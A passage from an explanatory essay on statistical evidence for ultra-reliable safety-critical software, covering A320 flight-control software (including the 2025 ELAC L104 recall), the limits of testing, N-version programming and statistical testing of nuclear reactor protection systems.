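10^-9 × 150,000,000 = 0.15

The same calculation for other totals gives these results.

| Fleet | Flight hours | Expected occurrences of one condition at 10^-9 per hour | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
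| Rushby's 100 aircraft, whole life | 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| A320 family to 2013 | 150 million | 0.15 | 14% |
| A320 family to 2025 | 370 million | 0.37 | 31% |
| A320 family, projected whole life | 1.2 billion | 1.2 | 70% |

Any reasonable person would anticipate a condition with a 70% chance of occurring. A manufacturer who wanted a 90% chance of avoiding it over the projected life would need a limit of about 9 × 10^-11 per hour, eleven times stricter than the guidance. Airbus could hardly have known this limit in 1988, since a manufacturer does not know at certification how many aircraft it will sell. Strong sales might therefore make a design fail the legal wording it would otherwise have satisfied.

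If the A320 family had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, its systems alone would be expected to cause about 37 catastrophes in 370 million hours. Boeing counts 33 hull losses from all causes, only 15 of them with deaths. Some did not happen in flight, such as the loss of an A321 to a cabin fire while it was parked at Busan in January 2025. So either there are far fewer than 100 such conditions or most of them are well below the limit. The record is much better evidence about the total than about any single condition, because one condition at the limit would be expected to cause only 0.37 catastrophes in that time, and seeing none would not be surprising.

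### JetBlue flight 1230 and a new software version

All of these calculations treat the family's flights as flights of a single design. But Airbus has changed the design many times, and in 2025 one software change turned out to matter.

On 30 October that year, a JetBlue A320 built in 2005 was flying from Cancun to Newark. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes it as cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when the nose pitched down. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

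BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary US information. It probably happened as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. In a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue blamed the second computer, which mechanics replaced.

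On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that it had found a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Replacing a single box, which would have fixed a worn-out part, was therefore not enough. EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November, but could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop.

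FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that half the world's A320-family fleet was temporarily grounded as a result. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change. Industry sources cited by RNZ (2025) said that airlines only had to restore the previous software on about two-thirds of the affected aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the work takes three hours of labour per aircraft and costs $255, excluding any parts.

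The possible consequences were much worse than the injuries over the Gulf. The FAA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the structure and make continued safe flight and landing impossible, which is an outcome in the catastrophic class.

### Was the software version at fault?

EASA attributes the problem to a susceptibility that a software update introduced, and links it to the JetBlue flight. Its July 2026 directive, which replaced the emergency order, still calls the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the incident, and the US investigation had not reached a final conclusion. Airbus and the regulators are confident enough that L104 had a weakness to ban it, but investigators have not established the exact sequence of events on that flight.

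Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a single energetic particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a memory cell or processor. Airliners do not normally carry the radiation-hardened chips that many satellites use, because these are bigger, heavier, slower and need more power. The main protection is to have several channels do the same calculation, so that the healthy ones can outvote a corrupted one. Software also affects how vulnerable a computer is, because it can add more protection. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, which let the program detect and repair a damaged copy.

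Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and the software had too little protection of its own. He makes clear that this is a guess, since Airbus has not published the details. It would explain why the same hardware, exposed to the same radiation, was acceptable with the earlier version.

The new functions were safety improvements. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) marks L104 as new and describes it as a way to reduce the threat of losing control in flight. L104 limited how far a pilot could raise the nose after certain failures had removed the normal protections, and kept other protections working after some double failures. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a 2025 discussion among system safety specialists, was astonished that the designers had got the system right, developed it further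 and then got it wrong.

Only flights made with L104 provide direct evidence about a fault that arrived with it, which excludes the 50 million flights by 2010 and most of those since. If airlines began to install L104 around February 2024, when Airbus listed it as new, and all 6,000 aircraft had received it at once, they would have made about 12 million flights with it before the JetBlue incident. Airlines install such updates gradually, so the true number was probably a good deal smaller. One upset in 12 million flights is roughly 8 × 10^-8 per flight, or 4.5 × 10^-8 per hour. At that rate, catastrophes would exceed 10^-9 per hour if more than about one in 45 such upsets broke the aircraft. A single event is a very weak basis for a rate, but that was clearly no reason to wait for a second event before acting.

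Counting flights may overstate the evidence even in this shorter record. If solar flares trigger the fault, flights on the same day share much of the same risk, so the demands are not independent. Several million flights in a quiet period would reveal little about how the computers behave in a solar storm. An assessor would also need to know how many of the flights took place under strong radiation.

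Going back to the previous version, L103+, was quick and also made statistical sense. Under Littlewood's advice, a newly corrected program would have had to start its count from zero. L103+ had already flown in the same aircraft on the same kinds of route, so airlines could keep its record, but they lost L104's additional protections. EASA's 2026 directive also allows later ELAC versions that Airbus has approved and that do not have the L104 configuration. Any new software among them starts with no airline flights, regardless of how many the A320 family has made.

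## Two studies of 1993: why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion hours

After the A320 made airliners dependent on flight-control software, Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that nobody could fully verify that the software had no errors. "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life," he said, as Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* (1991). Two papers published in 1993 explained why testing could not provide that verification. One, from NASA, used classical statistics, and the other, from London and Pisa, relied mainly on Bayes' theorem.

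### Waiting for a failure

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, sort systems by failure rate. Systems with low reliability fail more than once in a thousand hours, or 10^-3 times per hour. Moderate reliability covers rates from 10^-3 to 10^-7 failures per hour, and systems with lower rates are "ultrareliable". The aviation limit of 10^-9 failures per hour is one hundredth of the 10^-7 threshold.

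The 3/b rule counts hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli use an older method, which puts u identical units on test and waits until f of them have failed. If μ is the mean time to failure of one unit and the testers replace each unit that fails, the test lasts on average

μ × f/u

If they do not replace failed units, fewer are left running after each failure, and the average becomes

μ × (1/u + 1/(u − 1) + … + 1/(u − f + 1))

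For the first failure the two formulas agree. With ten units and three failures they give 0.30μ and 0.34μ, so replacement saves little.

Butler and Finelli take a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which makes μ about 10^10 hours. With replacement, the test would take this long:

| Units on test | Until the first failure | Until the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years | 3.4 million years |
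| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

The paper's figure of about 114,000 years assumes a test of ten systems, because fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more. It also assumes a requirement ten times stricter than the aviation limit of 10^-9 per hour. At the aviation limit, the same test would take 11,400 years, which is no more practical.

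A single failure is also weak evidence. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), a conference version of the paper, considers a test that wrongly rejects a good system 5% of the time. If the test stops at the first failure, it has a more than 50% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is ten times too high. Waiting for the third failure cuts that chance to about 1% but triples the length of the test.

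### Finding and fixing faults

Testers normally fix the faults they find, which makes failures less frequent. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and uses it to estimate the failure rate after the latest fix, without a long new test. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. The first version of one program failed on 98% of its inputs, and its sixth version failed on 0.08%. On the fitted curve, each fix divided the failure probability by about four.

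A program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To fail on only one flight in a billion, it must fail on no more than about 3 × 10^-15 of its inputs. If the trend continued that far, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs. The last one would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at normal speed. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

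Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers are left with faults that rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A better model would not help much, because testers have too few failures to learn from.

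### Several versions of the same program

Since redundancy works for hardware, some engineers proposed it for software. In their method, called N-version programming, separate teams write three versions of a program, all three run at once, and the majority decides the output. The system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is about 3p², or 3 × 10^-12. At one input per second, Butler and Finelli get a failure probability of about 10^-8 per hour. By the 3/b rule, 35 days of running without failure would support the one-in-a-million figure for each version. They note that without independence, the three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

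Testing for independence raises the original problem again. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, less than 1/300 of the true rate.

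Experiments on less reliable programs have produced a clear result. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

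Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the chance of this happening even once in a million independent tests would have been less than one in a billion.

Programmers can make the same mistakes without talking to each other, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on about one in ten thousand.

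In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Across a million tests, they counted 429 inputs on which two or more versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

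Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. About two-thirds of the groups had no failures at all, but a million inputs without a failure support only a claim of at most three failures per million. At ten inputs per second, that could still mean a failure every nine or ten hours.

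Voting among several versions is therefore a reasonable way to improve software, but it does not justify multiplying the versions' failure rates. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can refute independence, but nobody could run one long enough to confirm it for ultrareliable systems.

### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini ask what x hours without a failure imply about the next t hours. If p is the failure rate per hour, the chance of x clean hours is e^(−px). They start with a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every possible failure rate from zero upwards. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on each value of p after the test is proportional to e^(−px). These weights add up to 1/x, so the posterior density is

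x e^(−px)

The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−pt) over this posterior:

∫ e^(−pt) × x e^(−px) dp = x/(x + t)

When t equals x, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. It has a 10% chance of running for another 9,000, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion. To have a 90% chance of getting through a fleet's lifetime, it would first have to run without failure for nine such lifetimes. The classical calculation for the A320 gave 28 lifetimes because it also required 95% confidence.

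Like the uniform prior for an aircraft's p, this flat prior is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini admit. Its total weight is also infinite. They chose it partly because a more common prior for expressing ignorance, with weight proportional to 1/p, is unusable after a test with no failures, because its total weight is still infinite.

### What a better prior has to contain

An assessor with real knowledge of the system can do better, so Littlewood and Strigini work out what that knowledge would have to be. They suppose that the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and that the test lasts a thousand hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, and another gives it 49.9%. They conclude that an assessor who believes in a million-hour system after such a short test must have believed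 in it from the start.

This is slightly too strong. Whatever the prior, the chance of surviving t more hours after x clean ones is

(prior chance of surviving x + t hours) ÷ (prior chance of surviving x hours)

A clean test therefore raises confidence only to the extent that the assessor thought the system might fail it. With one prior from the same family, the chance of lasting a million hours starts at 25%, and a clean test doubles it to 50%. But an assessor with this prior also gives the system an even chance of failing in its first thousand hours. No sensible manufacturer with that much doubt would offer an airliner for certification. If the assessor is 99% sure that the test will be clean, passing it can raise the long-run chance of survival by only about 1% of its earlier value.

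A useful prior therefore has to contain good reasons to think that the failure rate is far below anything the test could detect. One possible source is the record of the development process. If a method has succeeded on all of k earlier products and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at

(k + 1)/(k + 2)

Ten past successes give a 92% probability that the next product will also succeed, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. A success here means a product that was in fact ultrareliable, and establishing that for even one product takes an enormous amount of service. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and nobody has a measure of similarity. It is not obvious, for instance, whether experience with automatic landing systems is good evidence about fly-by-wire controls.

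Adding a test to this evidence changes little. Suppose the process record leaves a 92% chance that the failure rate is 10^-9 per hour and an 8% chance that it is 10^-5. A thousand hours of testing without a failure would raise the 92% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because a system that fails once in 100,000 hours will pass such a test 99% of the time. The test could easily expose a system that fails every hundred hours, but a good process has probably already ruled out such a system.

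The system's structure is another source of evidence, but a model that calculates a program's reliability from its parts usually assumes that the program follows its design. Such a model leaves out design mistakes, which are the main worry.

Johnson and Butler would rather prove mathematically that the design is correct than try to measure its failure rate. They accept that a proof can rest on false assumptions or incomplete requirements. Littlewood and Strigini add that if a proof turns out to be wrong, it gives no indication of how unreliable the system is.

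Manufacturers can also improve a trusted product in small steps, leaving each version in service long enough to build a record. This works best when the parts interact in simple ways. In some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to add faults as to remove them. The A320's L104 software was one such small step, and airlines had to undo it.

### Faster tests

Butler and Finelli's figures assume that testing runs at the speed of real operation. A test can run much faster if the system is normally idle between inputs. With a tenth of a second per test, they calculate the average time to the first failure for systems that have to meet the same requirement but receive inputs at different rates:

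| Inputs in real use | Time to first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.1 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This helps with equipment that rarely has to act, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. A flight-control computer needs at least ten inputs a second, and its designers can do little to lower that rate. Butler and Finelli also warn that slower systems usually do more work on each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

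Computers have become far faster and cheaper since then. If 10,000 of them each simulated flight at a hundred times normal speed, they would complete 10^10 hours in just over a year. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests have become feasible. Like Zhao and colleagues, they now worry more about whether the simulator is realistic and whether testers can trust the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each output is correct.

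They also point out that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Other writers often credit them with a fixed limit they never proposed, such as a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand.

They are less happy about the other sources of evidence. Software engineers have used recommended practices for decades but have collected little data on how well these work. Nobody keeps count, for example, of how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false. An assessor would need such records to justify a strong prior.

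### Doubts about independence

A faulty oracle also undermines the assumption that tests are independent. If it cannot detect a certain kind of failure, it will miss that failure in every test, so more tests of the same kind provide no new evidence.

Salako and Zhao represent such links between tests with one extra number, q, the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of r clean demands in a row becomes

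(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − q)p/(1 − p))^(r − 1)

If q equals p, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^r. If q is larger than p, failures come in clusters, with long failure-free stretches between them. A system with a p of 0.001 has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 10,000 independent tests. If q is 0.999, so that failures come in runs of about a thousand, the same system has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If q is 1, the system passes any number of tests with probability 1 − p, so a system with a p of 10^-4 would have a 99.99% chance of passing a billion tests.

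Assessors rarely know q, but they may be able to say how much they doubt independence. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the few beliefs an assessor is willing to state and finds the least favourable prior that fits them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend this method to assessors who can state very little. The table below applies their formula to an assessor who begins 70% sure that p is at most 10^-5 and wants to know whether it is below 10^-4. In the last column, the assessor instead begins 70% sure that the software is fault-free, meaning that it has no design fault that could ever cause the failure.

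| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are surely independent | With 1% doubt about independence | With 1% doubt, if software may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| 50,000 | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 99% |
| 500,000 | practically 100% | 32% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.3% | 99% |

In the third column, hundreds of thousands of extra successes destroy the assessor's confidence, because a system that fails once in 100,000 demands is very unlikely to survive a million independent ones. As the run without failures grows, a test that cannot detect failures becomes the more plausible explanation. In their earlier paper, Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with priors that allow any value of p, though confidence took longer to fall when the assessor was more confident at the start. If the assessor thinks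 the software could be fault-free, confidence levels off below certainty instead of collapsing, because fault-free software would never fail a test.

After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is sure the tests are independent can be 99% confident that p is below 4.7 × 10^-5. Salako and Zhao find that a doubt of only 0.35% about independence raises this bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. A system with a p of 10^-5 has just a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, so the clean run reduces the weight on that explanation, while the doubt about independence keeps almost all of its weight. The doubt's share therefore grows from 0.35% to more than 1%, which is too much for a claim with 99% confidence.

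These are worst cases, because the least favourable prior turns any doubt about independence into perfect correlation. That is too pessimistic if the real concern is an occasional burst of bad weather, but about right if it is a broken oracle. Allowing for failures that are more evenly spaced than chance would make them has almost no effect on the result.

A few failures early in the test can help because they show that the tests can detect a failure. If a long enough run without failures follows, confidence can again approach certainty. Waiting for a safety-critical system to fail is undesirable, but testers could get some of the same reassurance by planting known faults in a copy of the program and checking that the tests find them. This would not show whether the tests can detect kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

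## Reactor protection systems: when tests can outnumber lifetime demands

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down if something goes dangerously wrong. Sensors track temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron activity. If the readings suggest that a pump has stopped or that coolant is escaping, the system drops the control rods into the core, which ends the chain reaction. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a safety system to include everything that detects the fault, decides how to respond and carries out the response, as well as any supporting services whose loss could stop the system working.

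A reactor protection system monitors the plant continuously, but a demand arises only when the reactor needs protecting. If that happens once or twice a year, a reactor that runs for 60 years will place 60 to 120 demands on the system. Strigini and Povyakalo use 100 lifetime demands in an example, whereas the A320 family makes 100 flights in less than four minutes.

### Tens of thousands of tests for a hundred demands

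ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, gives 10^-4 per demand as the best p that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. By the 3/b rule, supporting that value takes about 30,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%. A system that only just meets it has this chance of surviving 100 demands:

(1 − 10^-4)^100 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%

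Showing a 90% chance of no failure over the life of the A320 family's fleet would have taken 28 lifetimes of testing, or billions of flights. For a reactor protection system, the same claim also takes 28 lifetimes, but that is only 2,800 tests. At one minute per test, even 46,000 tests would take just 32 days. Testing is feasible, even though the protection software may be very complex, because the system faces so few demands in its lifetime.

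The assessor's prior also matters much less. With Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior, 46,000 clean tests give a 99.8% chance of surviving the next 100 demands. After only 1,000 tests the chance is 91%, and Strigini and Povyakalo get more than 95% if the assessor starts out 90% sure that the software is fault-free.

This advantage shrinks if many reactors use the same software. A hundred reactors with 100 demands each would make 10,000 demands, and with a p of 10^-4 the chance that none ends in failure is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a p of 10^-6, which would take about 4.6 million tests to demonstrate. Those tests would take nearly nine years on one rig, or about a year on nine rigs.

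### Sizewell B

A 1% chance of failure over a reactor's lifetime may still be too high when the result could be a large release of radioactive material. For Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor, ONR's guide gives the required failure probability for the protection as a whole as 10^-7 per demand. Demonstrating that directly with 99% confidence would require 46 million tests, which would take 88 years at one minute per test.

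The designers used two systems instead. The computer-based primary system would typically have a failure probability of 10^-3 and the secondary system 10^-4, which multiply to 10^-7 if the systems fail independently. The case for independence relied on the secondary system being simple hardware with no software. But in a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1989), a minister described the primary system as protecting against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones. The reactor would therefore depend on the computers alone in the rarest accidents.

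This worried the British Computer Society. Its task force said in an open letter, reported by The Independent, that the 100,000-line program was too long and complex to be completely reliable, and that it wanted a better secondary system. A minister said in another parliamentary answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*) that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

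Part of that case came from a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. According to Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, engineers planned to run it on a representative set of the equipment in the second half of 1992. The reactor started up in 1995. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, said that it was often difficult and expensive to show before licensing that such software was dependable enough. The group urged the organisations involved at Sizewell B to record what they had learned while they still remembered it. It also concluded that the reliability anyone could demonstrate for software was "quite modest", and that safety cases should not depend on more than that.

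ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. When a function needs a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4, ONR normally expects one of the two systems to be simple hardware.

### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

British practice relies on more than test counts. ONR's starting position is that any claim of a p better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system needs a robust justification, which has two parts.

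Production excellence means showing that the supplier built the system well. The supplier has to follow current standards, run a proper quality management system and test every function. If assessors find a weakness, the operator has to compensate with extra activities that address it.

Independent confidence-building is an examination of the finished product by people outside the supplier's organisation, preferably using different methods. They might analyse the source code with another tool or check that the machine code matches it. Statistical testing can go in either part, but suppliers rarely do it, so it is usually part of the independent examination.

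The results of the independent examination also bear on production excellence. If the examiners find many faults, ONR expects the operator to correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. This makes statistical sense because each fault is evidence about the process that let it through, and that process was a large part of the reason for trusting the software.

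Both parts have to be sound, though a stronger case in one may reduce what ONR asks for in the other. There is no formula for combining them. ONR wants the argument for software to rest mainly on evidence from design and development, with numbers in support. Nuclear Engineering International reported that regulators in Canada, France and the United States agreed with their British colleagues that such evidence is fundamental, but differed in how much weight they gave to probabilities.

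### 50,000 tests for the UK EPR

The UK EPR is the British version of a French pressurised water reactor, now under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. Its developers, EDF and AREVA, at first proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the real protection equipment and offered to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. The regulator, ONR, kept to its expectation of 50,000 in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, a formal list of what the companies had to settle. It also required them to schedule time after factory acceptance to run the tests on the final version of the software.

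With 5,000 clean tests, the companies could have claimed a p of about 9 × 10^-4 with 99% confidence, but would have had only 39% confidence in the 10^-4 they needed. With 50,000, their confidence in 10^-4 would have been just over 99%. ONR accepts a 50% confidence level for some plant-wide risk models, but even 50% confidence in 10^-4 takes about 7,000 clean tests.

EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report written before construction, adopts the figure of 50,000 and bases its time estimates partly on experience from Sizewell B. It also plans a mathematical comparison of the code with its specification and a check on the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. It excludes the operators' terminal from the statistical tests because they are impractical for a display in continuous use. The reactor also has a backup safety system without computers.

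*Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the University of Bristol's account of the impact of its own research, reports that EDF repeated the plan for Hinkley Point C in 2017 and that the developers of two other reactor designs made similar plans. According to ONR (2024), engineers in Erlangen, Germany, were running functional tests on the first version of the Hinkley software in March 2024, with a second version to follow for delivery to the site. These tests cannot count towards the 50,000 because they used an earlier version and were designed to check functions rather than to sample real demands.

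### Making up a demand and judging the response

Testers can't break a reactor's coolant pipes 50,000 times, so they have to simulate the demands. They list the events that could call for a shutdown and estimate how often each occurs. For each test they draw an event at random, use a model of the plant to calculate how temperatures, pressures and flows would change, and feed those signals to the protection system. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) point out in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that the tests must follow the operational profile as well as use realistic signals.

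*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF does this for smaller devices. To test a controller that releases steam pressure, engineers varied the starting pressure, the volume of the steam pipes and the rates at which pressure rose and fell. They compared each response with those of a model controller and the obsolete controller that the new one would replace. The comparison would miss any mistake that all three shared, but it did expose a wrong setting.

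Another device had to raise an alarm if strain in a structure changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. More than 3,000 tests of about a minute each included changes that were not quite fast enough to require an alarm, and others that were very fast but too short. These cases matter because a device stuck in the alarm position would pass every test in which an alarm is the right answer. The device failed to raise the alarm for some changes just beyond the limit because it rounded its time window down to a multiple of five seconds, which was undocumented. A steady rise of 70 units in seven seconds should set off the alarm, but over five seconds the rise is only 50 units.

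Running the tests is often the smaller part of the work. EDF spent £50,000 to £70,000 testing motor-protection relays to support a claim of only 10^-2 probability of failure per demand, which takes about 460 tests without a failure at 99% confidence. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more.

### Whether simulated demands match real ones

The relay tests weighted four protective functions equally, which looks more like a convenient assumption than a measured frequency. At worst, if every real demand involved the one function that fails, p in service would be four times its value in the tests, and a claim of 10^-2 would become 4 × 10^-2. This limit holds only if the tests within each function are realistic. If the testers left out some kind of demand altogether, the results put no limit on p for that kind.

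Rare accidents are a bigger problem for a reactor. If one kind of accident makes up a thousandth of all demands, it will come up about 50 times in 50,000 tests. Fifty tests without a failure show only, at 99% confidence, that the system fails in no more than 9% of such accidents. The overall p can still be below 10^-4 because these accidents are so rare. But at a plant like Sizewell B, they may be the ones in which the secondary system gives no protection. Testers can run extra tests of the rare accident, provided they do not count them as ordinary demands. Kuball's group also runs tests aimed at particular worries, which increase confidence but do not support a value of p.

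Accelerated testing also assumes that the time since the last reset makes no difference. ONR requires every test to start with the system in the same state, which answers Daniels and Tudor's objection that one run can affect the next. But a real protection system may have been running for months when a demand arrives. A 32-bit counter that adds one every millisecond overflows after about 50 days, and one-minute tests from a fresh start would never reveal the fault, however many were run. The EPR's software repeats a fixed cycle that events in the plant cannot interrupt, so such effects should be less likely. ONR also suggests testing a complete reactor safety system on site for about 12 months before active commissioning, which could expose a fault of this kind.

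### After a failed test

When the strain alarm failed, EDF's engineers changed its settings to allow for the rounding and ran a new set of tests, with no failures. They needed new tests because they had used the old ones to make the correction. By the 3/b rule, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that p is no more than 10^-3. Starting again is practical when a full set takes days or weeks, but doing so with an airline fleet would mean discarding years of service evidence.

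Repeated attempts at the tests still weaken the claim. A system with a probability of failure per test, p, of exactly 10^-4 has a 1% chance of passing 46,000 tests. If its developers make five attempts, and their changes never improve p, it has a nearly 5% chance of passing at least once. An assessor should therefore ask how many earlier sets of tests failed, and whether the engineers understood each fault they fixed.

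Not every failed test leads to a change in the device. The unit that displayed the strain alarm took longer to respond and restart than the testers expected. After checking with the manufacturer, EDF accepted the longer times and added them to the operating instructions. That is reasonable if the testers' expectation was wrong and the slower response is still safe. But it also turns failed tests into passes without changing the product, so the reasons for accepting the result need to be as convincing as those for a repair.

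### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers would often rather count past service than run new tests. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an advisory annex that gives the record they need. It sorts systems into four safety integrity levels, and Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table, which includes these figures:

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
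|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 300 | 460 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the 3/b rule and its 99% version to the strict end of each range. The reproduced table's level 1 entry for 99% confidence, 460,000 hours, must be wrong because it is lower than the 3 million hours for 95%. The correct figure is 4.6 million hours.

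The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers the annex nearly useless for software, because service records rarely meet its conditions. The software must have stayed at exactly the same version throughout, its past use must match its intended use, and no failures can have been missed. The chapter also rejects the compromise of accepting a slightly different record with slightly less confidence, since a small change in a program's inputs can completely change what the program does.

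A test campaign for a protection system has to satisfy the same conditions, but testers can freeze the version, choose the inputs and check every response. A service record usually comes from customers who installed updates, used the product in different ways and did not report every failure. A record of 46,000 failure-free demands is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of well-designed tests.

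## A calculation with the probability of fault-free software

Development assurance gives assessors confidence that software has no faults. It does not produce a failure rate, and Rushby and colleagues argue that nobody should expect one from it. By the final assessment, the assessors do not expect to find faults, and finding any would make them doubt the whole development process.

The extra work at the higher software levels could persuade an assessor that the program has fewer faults, or it could make the assessor more confident in one fixed claim. Rushby and colleagues base their theory on the fixed claim that the program is fault-free, meaning it has no fault that could cause the dangerous failure. The probability of fault-freeness, P0, is the probability the assessor gives this claim before service begins.

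Rushby credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Littlewood, who called such software possibly perfect. Perfection covers the requirements as well as the code, so a program that correctly follows the wrong requirements is not perfect.

Any particular program either is fault-free or is not, so P0 measures how strongly the assessor believes that it is. P0 can also describe the fraction of fault-free programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same problem with the same methods. This fraction is probably lower for harder problems.

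### A floor under the chance of survival

Let q now stand for the probability of failure per demand if the software does have a fault. Fault-free software, with probability P0, survives any number of demands. Faulty software, with probability 1 − P0, survives n independent demands with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of n demands without a failure is therefore

P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^n

Here is the effect when q is one in a million:

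| Flights (n) | Survival if the fault is certainly there | Survival if P0 is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10^6 | 36.8% | 93.7% |
| 10^8 | about 4 × 10^-42 % | 90.0% |
| 10^9 | practically zero | 90.0% |

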